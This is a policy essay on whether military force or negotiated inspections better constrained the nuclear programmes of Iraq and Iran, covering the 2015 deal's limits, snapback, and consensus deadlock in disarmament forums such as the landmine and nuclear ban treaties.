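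In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program much. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and outsiders would probably have noticed if Iraq had tried. Reiter also thinks the raid may have made Saddam Hussein more committed to getting a nuclear weapon.

*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, disagrees. It argues that Israel's raids on Osirak and, in 2007, on a Syrian reactor delayed both countries' programmes far longer than technical problems would have. Syria is the stronger example, because it never rebuilt its reactor and no secret crash programme has come to light. Defenders of the Osirak raid can also argue that without it, Iraq would have had a reactor running for most of the 1980s.

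The disagreement is about what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor. Iraq may have been gathering the means to build a bomb before it formally decided to build one, in which case the raid sped up a decision that was coming anyway. It is easier to show that the raid made Iraq's nuclear program harder to monitor. French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been present at Osirak, but outsiders knew very little about the enrichment work that replaced it. Inspectors who entered Iraq in 1991 were surprised by how far that work had advanced. By then Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost a war, which did more than the raid to keep it from finishing a bomb.

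INSS concedes that Israel's enemies learned from both attacks and made their later sites harder to hit. Iran, for instance, built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain.

### How inspectors disarmed Iraq

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons work and its longer-range missiles. A ban on Iraqi exports, mostly oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had done so. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, handled most of the inspections, and the IAEA handled the nuclear ones.

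Iraq at first falsely denied having a programme to enrich uranium, but in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying away the equipment. That September inspectors found documents on weapon design, and Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days to get the papers back. Iraq had also secretly destroyed many of its weapons in the summer of 1991 and kept poor records, so it later had trouble proving that the weapons were gone.

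Over the next few years inspectors checked Iraq's statements against the records of foreign suppliers, destroyed about 690 tonnes of chemical agents and put cameras in factories that could make more. In 1995 Iraq admitted making biological weapons, and the next year inspectors demolished its main production plant. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

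Besides disarming Iraq, the United States wanted Saddam out of power. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift the sanctions while Saddam was in power. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and in 1998 Congress made it American policy to support Saddam's removal. Since the United States could veto any resolution to end the sanctions, Iraq had little to gain by proving it had disarmed.

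The wider American aims can't explain all of Iraq's behaviour. Its first false declarations came in April 1991, before Bush's statement. Saddam was protecting his own security sites, and he told American interrogators after his capture that he had not wanted to look weak to Iran. The American aims explain more about Iraq's decision to stop cooperating in 1998, after seven years without full sanctions relief.

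The United States and Britain responded to that refusal with four days of bombing in December 1998. The inspectors left just before the bombing began, and Iraq kept them out until November 2002, when American forces were gathering for an invasion. The threat restored access, and in about four months the inspectors carried out hundreds of visits and found no active weapons programme. The United States invaded in March 2003 anyway.

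In an essay about a possible attack on Iran, Braut-Hegghammer called the air strikes of 1991–2003 largely ineffective and argued that containment of Iraq had crumbled. That seems too harsh on containment. Political support for the sanctions was weakening, but the weapons programmes had stopped. The inspectors probably contributed more to this than the bombing did, because they could find things whose location nobody outside Iraq had known, whereas pilots needed to know the location of a target before they could bomb it.

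### What the attacks did to Iran's programme

Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Both countries began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. The table combines figures from two IAEA reports, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) and *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), with later statements.

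| Item | Before the first attack | Known in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three working enrichment plants, at Natanz and Fordow | Operating | Destroyed or badly damaged; no sign of repair |
| Fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan | Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 | Exact location, condition and contents unknown |
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | 440.9 kg, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | Amount and location unverified |
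| All enriched uranium | About 9,875 kg | Amount and location unverified |
| Stock of centrifuges | Uncertain, because Iran had closed the workshops to inspectors in 2021 | Unknown |

The second campaign did less damage to the nuclear programme than the first. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant, severe damage to a plant that made heavy water (which some reactors need), and damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor.

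The IAEA believes that about half of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was in tunnels at Isfahan, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). Before the second attack, the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance in satellite images and asked to go in, but Iran refused. Uranium at 60 percent has already had most of the enrichment that a weapon needs, so even a small hidden plant could complete the rest, which is why the fourth plant matters. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that they have still not seen it.

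Inspections partly resumed between the two attacks. The IAEA and Iran agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled them on 20 November in response to a critical resolution by the agency's board. Even so, by 27 February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged nuclear facilities at least once. The other was a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. The attack the next day stopped the visits, and since then Iran has admitted inspectors only to Bushehr.

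The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium often enough to notice within a month if a bomb's worth goes missing. By late November 2026, it had not checked Iran's for 17 months. According to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*, IAEA chief Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no work to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. That is reassuring about the sites the agency can watch by satellite, but it is little evidence of what is happening in tunnels or at places the agency doesn't know about.

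### Did force help with Iran?

The strongest argument for the attacks is that they gained time. Before June 2025, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could build a bomb within three to six months of deciding to. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, a gain of three to nine months. Two months into the 2026 war, that estimate had not changed.

These figures measure how fast Iran could move if it tried. Sixteen months passed between the first strikes and Grossi's October statement, longer than Iran was estimated to need, and nobody has reported a bomb or a rebuilt plant. Iran may be holding back because it expects any new work to be bombed. If so, the real delay is longer than the estimates suggest. But the bombing may not have caused Iran's restraint. Iran may never have decided to build a weapon, since American intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe it stopped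 working on a warhead in 2003.

The setback could also be larger than the agencies think. David Albright, a former inspector, argues that Israel's killing of leading scientists makes it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, points to the destruction of Iran's air defences, which would leave the country less able to protect a rush to build a weapon.

Force has produced less leverage than its supporters hoped. Iran's position is much the same as it was before the bombing began, apart from its offer to dilute the uranium.

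The main argument against the attacks is that they left the outside world unable to monitor Iran's uranium. Iran itself decided to bar inspectors, and the IAEA maintains that a state can't suspend its safeguards duties because others threaten it. But the refusal was predictable. Iran accused the agency of helping the attackers, and Grossi "vigorously" rejected the accusation (Massoud, 2025, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran but barred*). A government that has just been attacked has an obvious reason to keep anyone from confirming where its remaining uranium is, whether or not it wants a bomb.

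The attacks may also have strengthened Iran's motive to build a bomb. Iranian hardliners now openly call for one, although the government says it will stay in the NPT. Outsiders cannot tell whether the private debate has shifted further. The strikes of 28 February killed Ali Khamenei, the leader who had the final say on whether to build a bomb.

The timing of the attacks also damaged trust in negotiations, because both interrupted talks with Washington. Grossi attended the round in Geneva on 26 February 2026, two days before the second attack, and the two sides had scheduled technical discussions in Vienna for the following week. In terms of the earlier example, Iran has reason to estimate the risk of being attacked while cooperating at much more than 10 percent, and stronger threats won't lower that estimate.

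Iran told the IAEA on 2 February that removing the threats "would create the necessary conditions" for more cooperation. By November it had increased its demands, and its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, was saying that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met.

On the present evidence, the attacks set Iran back by months, possibly more, but left enough uranium for ten bombs unaccounted for. They might still seem worthwhile if Iran was about to build a weapon in 2025, but American intelligence at the time did not think it was. More bombing is unlikely to destroy the uranium, which Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, thinks is probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. American officials have considered sending in ground troops to seize it, but the operation would be dangerous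 and the stockpile may have moved. The IAEA is instead urging Iran to take "incremental steps" towards readmitting inspectors, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran would have more reason to start if Washington and Israel promised not to attack while inspectors counted the uranium, and if it had some way to penalise them for breaking that promise.

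## Writing steps, inspections and penalties into a deal

The 2015 nuclear deal used limits, inspections and deadlines to address most of the ways Iran might cheat, and UN sanctions could return automatically if Iran broke it. Iran accepted these terms even though they gave it no way to penalise the United States or the other parties for a breach. The 2015 deal and the smaller one that preceded it in 2013 are still the best examples of how to draft an exchange of this kind, partly because of what went wrong.

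Natural uranium is 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Enriching uranium means raising that share, which centrifuges do by spinning uranium gas. Most power stations need 3 to 5 percent, and bombs need about 90. The negotiators mainly judged a proposed limit by its effect on breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough material for one weapon after deciding to do so.

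### A small exchange first

Iran and the six powers reached the interim deal, the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), after the secret talks in Oman. It ran for six months, and they could renew it if they all agreed.

Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent. It agreed to dilute about half of the uranium it had enriched to 20 percent and keep the rest in a form suited to reactor fuel. It also agreed not to install more centrifuges, run the idle ones, or start its reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every day.

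In return, the United States and the European Union suspended sanctions on petrochemicals and gold, stopped trying to reduce Iran's oil sales further, and promised no new nuclear sanctions. AG Friedensforschung, a German peace research group, put the relief at about $7 billion over the six months. Of this, $4.2 billion was frozen oil money, which Iran received in eight instalments, two of which depended on how much uranium it had diluted.

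Starting small limited what each side could lose. No instalment was larger than $550 million, and Washington could have withheld the rest if Iran had cheated. If Washington had stopped paying, Iran could have gone back to making 20 percent uranium. Washington could not have recovered the money Iran had already received, and Iran would have needed months to replace the diluted uranium. But the main oil and banking sanctions stayed in force and Iran kept most of its centrifuges, so both governments still had plenty to bargain with. The freeze also kept Iran from improving its position during the talks.

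The memorandum that Trump and Iran's president signed in June 2026 started with much more. It called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and let it sell oil freely at once, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that the United States would waive sanctions but not end them permanently. Oil can leave port within days, while inspectors would first have to find and measure uranium that may be in bombed tunnels. So Iran could collect its main benefit long before it diluted the uranium. The memorandum collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz before anyone could test its nuclear terms.

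### The limits of 2015

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) reproduces the full deal. These were its main limits:

| Limit | Duration | Way of cheating it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 old-model centrifuges enriching uranium, all at Natanz | 10 years | A quick dash at a known plant |
| Enrichment to 3.67 percent at most | 15 years | Doing most of the work for a bomb under a civilian label |
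| A stockpile of 300 kg of enriched uranium gas at most | 15 years | Saving up material for a dash |
| No uranium at Fordow, the plant inside a mountain | 15 years | Enriching where bombs might not reach |
| No extraction of plutonium from spent fuel | 15 years | Switching to a plutonium bomb |
| Monitoring of centrifuge rotors | 20 years | Equipping a secret plant |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | Supplying a secret plant |
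| A deadline for access to suspicious sites | 15 years | Stalling while removing evidence |

The limits reinforce one another. To run a secret enrichment plant, Iran would need uranium and centrifuges that inspectors had never counted, so it would have to hide a mine and a workshop as well as the plant.

Iran had to cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds, to 6,104, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015). Of these, 5,060 were at Natanz and 1,044 stayed at Fordow without uranium. Iran also shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of the Arak reactor with concrete. Iran acted first, but the sanctions relief began on 16 January 2016, the same day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken these steps.

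### From two months to a year

The Obama administration estimated that the deal would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. A rough calculation gives similar results.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Producing one bomb's worth of material, about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, takes about 5,400 units if a state starts from natural uranium, but only about 1,460 if it starts from uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, because most of the work goes into the first few percent. One of Iran's old centrifuges does roughly 0.9 units a year.

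Before the deal, Iran had about 10,000 centrifuges running and enough low-enriched uranium for several bombs. Under the deal, its 300 kg of gas would contain about 200 kg of uranium, enough for only a quarter of a bomb. Iran would have to make the rest from natural uranium, which would raise the enrichment work needed to about 4,420 separative work units.

| | Before the deal | Fewer centrifuges only | Smaller stockpile only | Both |
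|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working centrifuges | 10,000 | 5,060 | 10,000 | 5,060 |
| Work they can do in a year | 9,000 | 4,550 | 9,000 | 4,550 |
| Work needed for one bomb | 1,460 | 1,460 | 4,420 | 4,420 |
| Breakout time | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |

Halving the number of running centrifuges doubles the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and shrinking its uranium stockpile triples it, so the two together multiply it by six. If Iran could quickly reconnect all 19,000 of its centrifuges, that longer time would fall to about three months. The deal therefore made Iran remove the spare centrifuges and their pipework and store them under monitoring.

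The cap on the enrichment level matters most if some material goes missing. Turning 60 percent enriched uranium into enough material for a bomb takes only about 60 units of enrichment work, which a hidden plant with 200 old centrifuges could do in about four months.

These figures are based on the machines running well and Iran making its dash at plants the IAEA knows about. They also leave out the time needed to turn the uranium into a working bomb. A year was an estimate of how long other governments would have to react, and it is weak evidence of whether Iran would ever try.

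### The 24-day limit

Inspectors could visit the Natanz enrichment plant daily. For a site that Iran had not declared, they first had to explain their suspicions and ask for clarification. If the answer didn't satisfy them, they could request access in writing, which began a process of up to 24 days. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle the matter. If they failed to, the Joint Commission (Iran, the six powers and the EU) had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three days to do it.

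Decisions needed the votes of five of the commission's eight members. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU together had exactly five votes, so they could overrule Iran even if Russia and China sided with it. After the United States left in 2018, the other four no longer had enough votes to do this.

Critics of the deal said that 24 days would let Iran clean up a site, but how much it could hide depended on the kind of work done there. Uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove, and in 2003 inspectors found some at a Tehran workshop that Iran had renovated after keeping them out for months. Computer modelling of a weapon, or tests with ordinary explosives, would leave much less behind. The stage before the written request also had no deadline, so Iran could delay by offering explanations. Even so, a fixed limit was better than an open-ended argument about access,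 such as the one that gradually weakened inspections in Iraq.

### When the limits expired

Iran wanted to end up with the same rights as any other non-nuclear member of the NPT, so it would not accept permanent limits on enrichment. Most of the limits began in January 2016. The centrifuge cap was due to end in January 2026, and the caps on the stockpile and the enrichment level in January 2031.

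Supporters of the deal hoped that by the time the limits expired, Iran's government would have changed its aims or would have too much trade to lose. Opponents replied that Iran only had to wait, and President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about 13 years. However, the negotiators probably could not have secured any limits without agreeing to let them expire.

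A less obvious flaw was that the automatic UN penalty would expire in October 2025, more than five years before the caps on stockpile and enrichment level. If the deal had survived, the Security Council would have had to agree on new sanctions in the ordinary way after a breach in 2028.

### A vote that one country could not lose

Western negotiators worried that if they lifted UN sanctions and Iran then cheated, Russia or China would veto new ones. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) explains how the drafters avoided this problem.

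Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, if a participant complained of "significant non-performance", the UN Security Council would vote on whether to continue sanctions relief rather than on whether to reimpose sanctions. If no resolution to continue the relief passed within 30 days, the old sanctions would return. One permanent member could therefore restore them by vetoing the resolution, even if the other 14 members voted for it. Russia and China accepted this mechanism, known as snapback, in advance by voting for Resolution 2231.

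A participant only had to believe, not prove, that there had been a significant breach. The resolution did not define "significant", as FDD (2020), a Washington group hostile to the deal, pointed out. The deal called for participants to use its dispute process first, which could take 35 days, so Galbraith counts at least 65 days from the first complaint to the return of sanctions. Iran could have finished making the uranium before then if its breakout time was two months, whereas a breakout time of a year would leave ten months for the sanctions to have some effect.

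Galbraith thought it was worth letting a single state trigger the penalty in this case, but recommended stricter conditions in most future resolutions. One option she mentions is to require two permanent members to trigger it. That rule would have blocked the August 2020 attempt to use snapback but allowed the 2025 one, when two permanent members acted together. In 2020 the United States tried alone, two years after leaving the deal. In a letter circulated at the United Nations (2020), it argued that its exit affected only a non-binding political arrangement and left its rights under the resolution intact. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and the Council took no action.

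### Britain, France and Germany use it

On 28 August 2025 the three European governments notified the Council that Iran was in significant breach. They offered to support a delay if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran agreed on inspection procedures with the IAEA in September, but the Europeans did not think this was enough.

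On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue the sanctions relief. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained, so the resolution failed without a veto. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision until 18 April 2026. Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025) contains the proposal's text. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

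The expiry date probably hurried the Europeans. If they had waited past 18 October without an extension, they would have permanently lost the power to restore the sanctions. A penalty with a fixed end date gives the states that can impose it a reason to do so just before that date, even if negotiators need more time.

The Europeans had a much better case than the United States had in 2020, though Iran and Russia both objected. Iran's Foreign Ministry said the Europeans had bypassed the deal's dispute process, and the Europeans replied that they had started it in January 2020. Russia argued that the Europeans had lost the right to complain by breaking the deal themselves, and they had in fact kept some sanctions that they were due to lift in October 2023. Lawyers can argue about whether a state in breach may still invoke such a clause, but the resolution required only that a participant believe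 there was a significant breach. By then Iran held over 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

### Sanctions without a committee

Russia and China maintain that Resolution 2231 and all the old UN sanctions ended on 18 October 2025, but the EU, Britain, Japan and others have put the restored sanctions into their own law.

The disagreement has stopped most of the UN's enforcement work. In March 2026 Russia and China objected even to holding a Council meeting on the subject. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so they lost by 11 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. But the sanctions committee still had no chair in September and could not work. Diplomats said that Russia and China had also rejected all eight experts proposed for the panel meant to monitor the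 sanctions. On 17 September the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

The drafters had protected the sanctions from a veto, but not the appointments and renewals needed to enforce them. Western governments may now set up a monitoring team outside the UN, as they did for North Korea, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*.

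Individual states' compliance with the UN measures is hard to judge. In 2026 Turkey revoked the licence of an Iranian bank, and the United Arab Emirates, Oman and Iraq barred Iranian airlines, but the US Treasury presents these steps as results of its own secondary sanctions campaign (dpa-AFX's *Iran's Economy Is In Free-fall After 100 Days Of Operation Economic Outcast*). The UN measures cover arms, missile technology and the assets of named people and firms, but not oil purchases. American sanctions and the naval blockade have probably done far more economic damage.

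Snapback also failed to change Iran's nuclear conduct. It was designed as a threat to withdraw sanctions relief, which is strongest while the state is receiving that relief. Suppose the relief was worth 50 units a year to Iran, 40 of them from the United States. Iran stood to lose all 50 by cheating in 2016, but only 10 after the United States ended its share of the relief in 2018.

### The breach with no penalty

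The IAEA's reports showed Iran keeping to the main limits from January 2016 until the spring of 2019. Iran slightly exceeded a limit on heavy water twice in 2016, and corrected this by sending the excess abroad. When Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, he objected to its terms, including the expiry dates, and did not need to show that Iran had broken the deal.

In the deal, the United States promised not to reimpose sanctions. But while the EU and the UN had terminated their main sanctions, the United States had mostly only suspended its own, and the administration would ask Congress to repeal some of them only after eight years. A president could therefore restore the most damaging sanctions without anyone else's approval.

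Iran could complain to the Joint Commission, whose members had no means of punishing Washington. As a participant in the deal, it could also have notified the Security Council, but the only penalty in the resolution was the return of sanctions on Iran. Iran's one practical remedy was to stop keeping its own commitments "in whole or in part", which would give the Europeans grounds for snapback.

Iran waited a year while European governments tried to preserve its trade. They set up a company to handle payments outside the American banking system, but it completed only one transaction, because few firms would risk their American business. Iran then dropped its limits one by one:

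- In July 2019 it exceeded the 300 kg stockpile and 3.67 percent enrichment caps.
- In November 2019 it resumed enrichment at Fordow.
- In January 2020 it said it would no longer observe the limit on centrifuges.
- In January 2021 it began enriching to 20 percent.
- In February 2021 it ended the extra inspections that the deal had added.
- In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60 percent.

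The early steps look like an attempt to bargain, because they were small and came about 60 days apart, and Iran offered to reverse them if it got economic relief. The steps of 2021 were much more serious. When the extra inspections ended, the IAEA lost knowledge of Iran's centrifuges that it has never recovered. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, told Congress that Iran could produce one bomb's worth of material in about 12 days, compared with about 12 months when the United States left the deal.

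### What might have protected the deal

During the Vienna talks of 2021–22, Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not leave the nuclear deal again, and negotiators and analysts have suggested several ways to provide one.

Requiring the US Congress to approve any agreement, as some want, would have prevented the 2015 Iran deal. In May 2015 Congress gave itself 60 days to review the deal, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies. Opponents had a majority in both houses but fell two votes short of the 60 they needed to force a decision in the Senate. Senate approval would not have stopped a president from leaving the deal either. In 2019 Trump withdrew from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the Senate had approved by 93 votes to five.

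A law repealing specific sanctions would protect Iran better, although presidents can reimpose many of them under emergency powers. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January, Says 'Don't Feel Sorry'*, so the law would need their votes as well as Trump's signature. That would make it hard to pass, but a later president of either party would find it more awkward to undo.

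Staged relief would extend the 2013 method, exchanging small payments for small steps over several years. It would not have stopped Trump from leaving the deal in 2018. But Iran would still have had more of its centrifuges and uranium, so it would have lost less and might have had less reason to retaliate. In return, the other governments would have had to accept a shorter breakout time. Staging also works poorly for trade, because a company won't build a factory in Iran because of a six-month waiver.

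With escrow, a third party would hold money and release it to Iran if the United States reimposed sanctions while inspectors were still certifying Iran's compliance. After the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, Iran's oil exports fell by about 2 million barrels a day, worth roughly $44 billion a year at $60 a barrel. Congress was very unlikely to let Obama set aside that much for Iran, and a smaller sum would not have deterred Trump. But even a few billion dollars might have persuaded Iran to keep to the limits for longer, provided that Washington could not block the account, as it could with the Iranian money held in Qatar in 2023.

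The agreement could also have specified Iran's permitted response. For example, it could have let Iran raise its stockpile from 300 kg to 600 kg if Washington reimposed sanctions, while all other limits and inspections continued. By the earlier arithmetic, that would have shortened breakout time from about 12 months to about nine. Iran would have had a lawful way to retaliate and a reason to stop there, because going further would have exposed it to snapback. This would not have prevented the American exit either, and Iran might eventually have exceeded the permitted response if it got no relief. But inspectors would probably have kept their access for longer, and that access would have been worth more than any single limit.

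Qatar and Pakistan have reportedly gone back to some of the 2015 terms. Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), relaying unnamed sources on Al Arabiya, reported that in November 2026 they were discussing a 3.67 percent cap, help from a third country in diluting the 60 percent uranium, and the release of $6–9 billion in frozen assets. No agreement followed that month. In June, Iran had claimed that the United States would release $12 billion, while American officials suggested that Iran would have to spend the money on American goods (The National's *Iran says agreement reached with US to release $12 billion* (2026)). Paying in instalments from an account outside both countries, as inspectors confirmed each batch of diluted uranium, would protect both sides' money better than either version, but it would not protect Iran from being bombed halfway through.

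## Making rules without the states that refuse

Staged payments, inspections and automatic penalties are useful only with a state that will sign a deal. If a state refuses, the other governments can keep negotiating until it agrees, or make a rule among themselves and hope the state joins later or changes its conduct without joining.

The case for waiting is that a limit on weapons achieves little without the states that have them. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, explain that many governments think decisions about security need consensus to be legitimate and workable. Consensus means that no state formally objects, so a government can let a text pass without liking all of it. But delegates delete whatever someone objects to. The NPT review conference of May 2026 failed even though delegates had removed the draft's concerns about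 North Korea's programme and its call for new American–Russian arms talks, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

### How one member stops all work

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members, including every nuclear-armed state. It and its predecessors drafted the NPT and the treaties banning biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests. But it has not held substantive negotiations for more than 25 years.

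The Conference on Disarmament's rules of procedure (2003) allow any member to block negotiations. Rule 18 requires consensus for every decision. Rule 28 requires a new programme of work each year, so an agreement to negotiate lapses at the end of the session, and any member can block its renewal. Under rule 47, changing the rules takes a decision of the Conference, which also requires consensus, so any member can block an attempt to remove the veto.

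In May 2009 the members agreed on a programme that included talks on ending the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Pakistan then held up the practical arrangements until the session ended, and it has opposed those talks ever since. It argues that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stock of material.

A state can stop a proposal without voting against it. In June 2013 Iran's ambassador, then president of the Conference, proposed a simplified programme of work. Dalbert reports in *No action on CD/1952* that no delegation formally opposed it, but the ambassador knew that some members did not accept it, so he took no action on it.

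Pakistan denies that it is to blame. According to Dawn, its ambassador, Zamir Akram, told a UN committee that the members did not agree on nuclear disarmament or the other agenda items either. He had a point, since other governments can keep their objections quiet when one country objects openly. When members discussed reform in 2013, Russia, India, Iran, Algeria and the United States joined Pakistan in resisting any reinterpretation of the consensus rule, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CD discusses revitalisation efforts*.

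The deadlock now affects routine business too. The Conference's president said in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2022) that members could not agree on one remaining paragraph of their 2022 annual report, so they issued a version containing little beyond the next year's dates. The Conference on Disarmament (2025) reported holding 29 formal plenary meetings that year. In August 2026 its Pakistani president compared it to a bus whose passengers cannot agree on a destination, and said the bus was not at fault (Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026)). The comparison leaves out that the Conference's rules let a single member block a decision.

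### Taking the text to a vote

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so governments can take a treaty text there when a state blocks it elsewhere. They did this in 1996, after India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in Geneva. Australia submitted the text to the Assembly, which adopted it although India voted against it. But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. Nine of them have either not ratified it, like the United States and China, or withdrawn their ratification, like Russia, so the treaty is still not in force 30 years later.

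The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, had an easier condition for entry into force. The United States had insisted that the talks work by consensus, as Reaching Critical Will (2009) noted. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the final text, so the UN General Assembly adopted it by vote days later, 154 to three. The treaty needed ratification by any 50 states and entered into force in 2014. China joined in 2020, but Russia and the United States are still outside. Drafters who want to go ahead without a state must therefore avoid requiring its ratification as well as its agreement to the text.

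Governments now face the same choice over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, gave themselves two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. Seven countries had wanted to open treaty negotiations. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the mandate. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call for negotiations (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

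Those 163 states could take the matter to the Assembly or to a conference of their own. They would probably get a stronger treaty, but without some of the leading developers of the weapons. Its value would depend on how much it could influence states that never joined.

### The landmine ban

Governments tried this with antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. After members of the conventional weapons convention failed to agree on a ban in 1996, Canada invited willing states to write their own treaty. They finished it in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits using, making, stockpiling and transferring these mines. It doesn't penalise states for staying out, but its supporters hoped to stigmatise the weapon so thoroughly that even non-members would avoid it.

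The treaty greatly reduced its members' arsenals. Ninety-four of them have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign for the ban, so it has an interest in showing success, but few other disarmament treaties have a comparable record.

The effect on non-members is harder to establish. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. By 2025 only 12 non-members made them or reserved the right to, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be actively making them, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). The United States never joined, but it stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. The treaty therefore did not prompt the moratorium, though campaigners sometimes cite the moratorium as an effect of the stigma.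 The treaty may have helped to keep it in place until November 2024, when the United States announced that it was sending mines to Ukraine.

The stigma against landmines has had little effect on the heaviest users. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the campaign began its reports in 1999, and Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. Half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty banning mines.

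### Five members leave

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five border Russia and cited the danger from it. Poland wants to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's purchase would equal more than a quarter of all the mines treaty members have destroyed.

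Military need doesn't fully explain the withdrawals from the mine ban. In January 2024 the Latvian army advised against leaving, and its commander said that mines did not work well against mechanised infantry and that better weapons were available. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving. In March 2025 the Baltic and Polish defence ministers recommended withdrawal, saying their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". The ministers may have wanted to show resolve, or to avoid giving up an option that Russia kept. Either way, staying in the ban had become politically difficult for the members most threatened by Russia.

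Ukraine could not leave, because a state's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. It argued that it had relied on the Budapest Memorandum when it joined, and that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances. The Campaign replies that members accepted the ban "under any circumstances", which plainly includes war. The Campaign has the better legal argument, but the treaty's members have no practical way to enforce the ban. Ukraine now makes and uses antipersonnel mines, including types delivered by drone.

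### The nuclear ban

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a 2024 speech that most governments' frustration at the slow pace of disarmament led to negotiations on a nuclear ban (United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Conference on Disarmament to Move Humanity Closer to Peace*). As with landmines, the negotiators worked outside the consensus forums, under rules that allowed a vote. In July 2017 a conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member present, voted against it, objecting that the text conflicted with its NATO obligations and lacked adequate verification.

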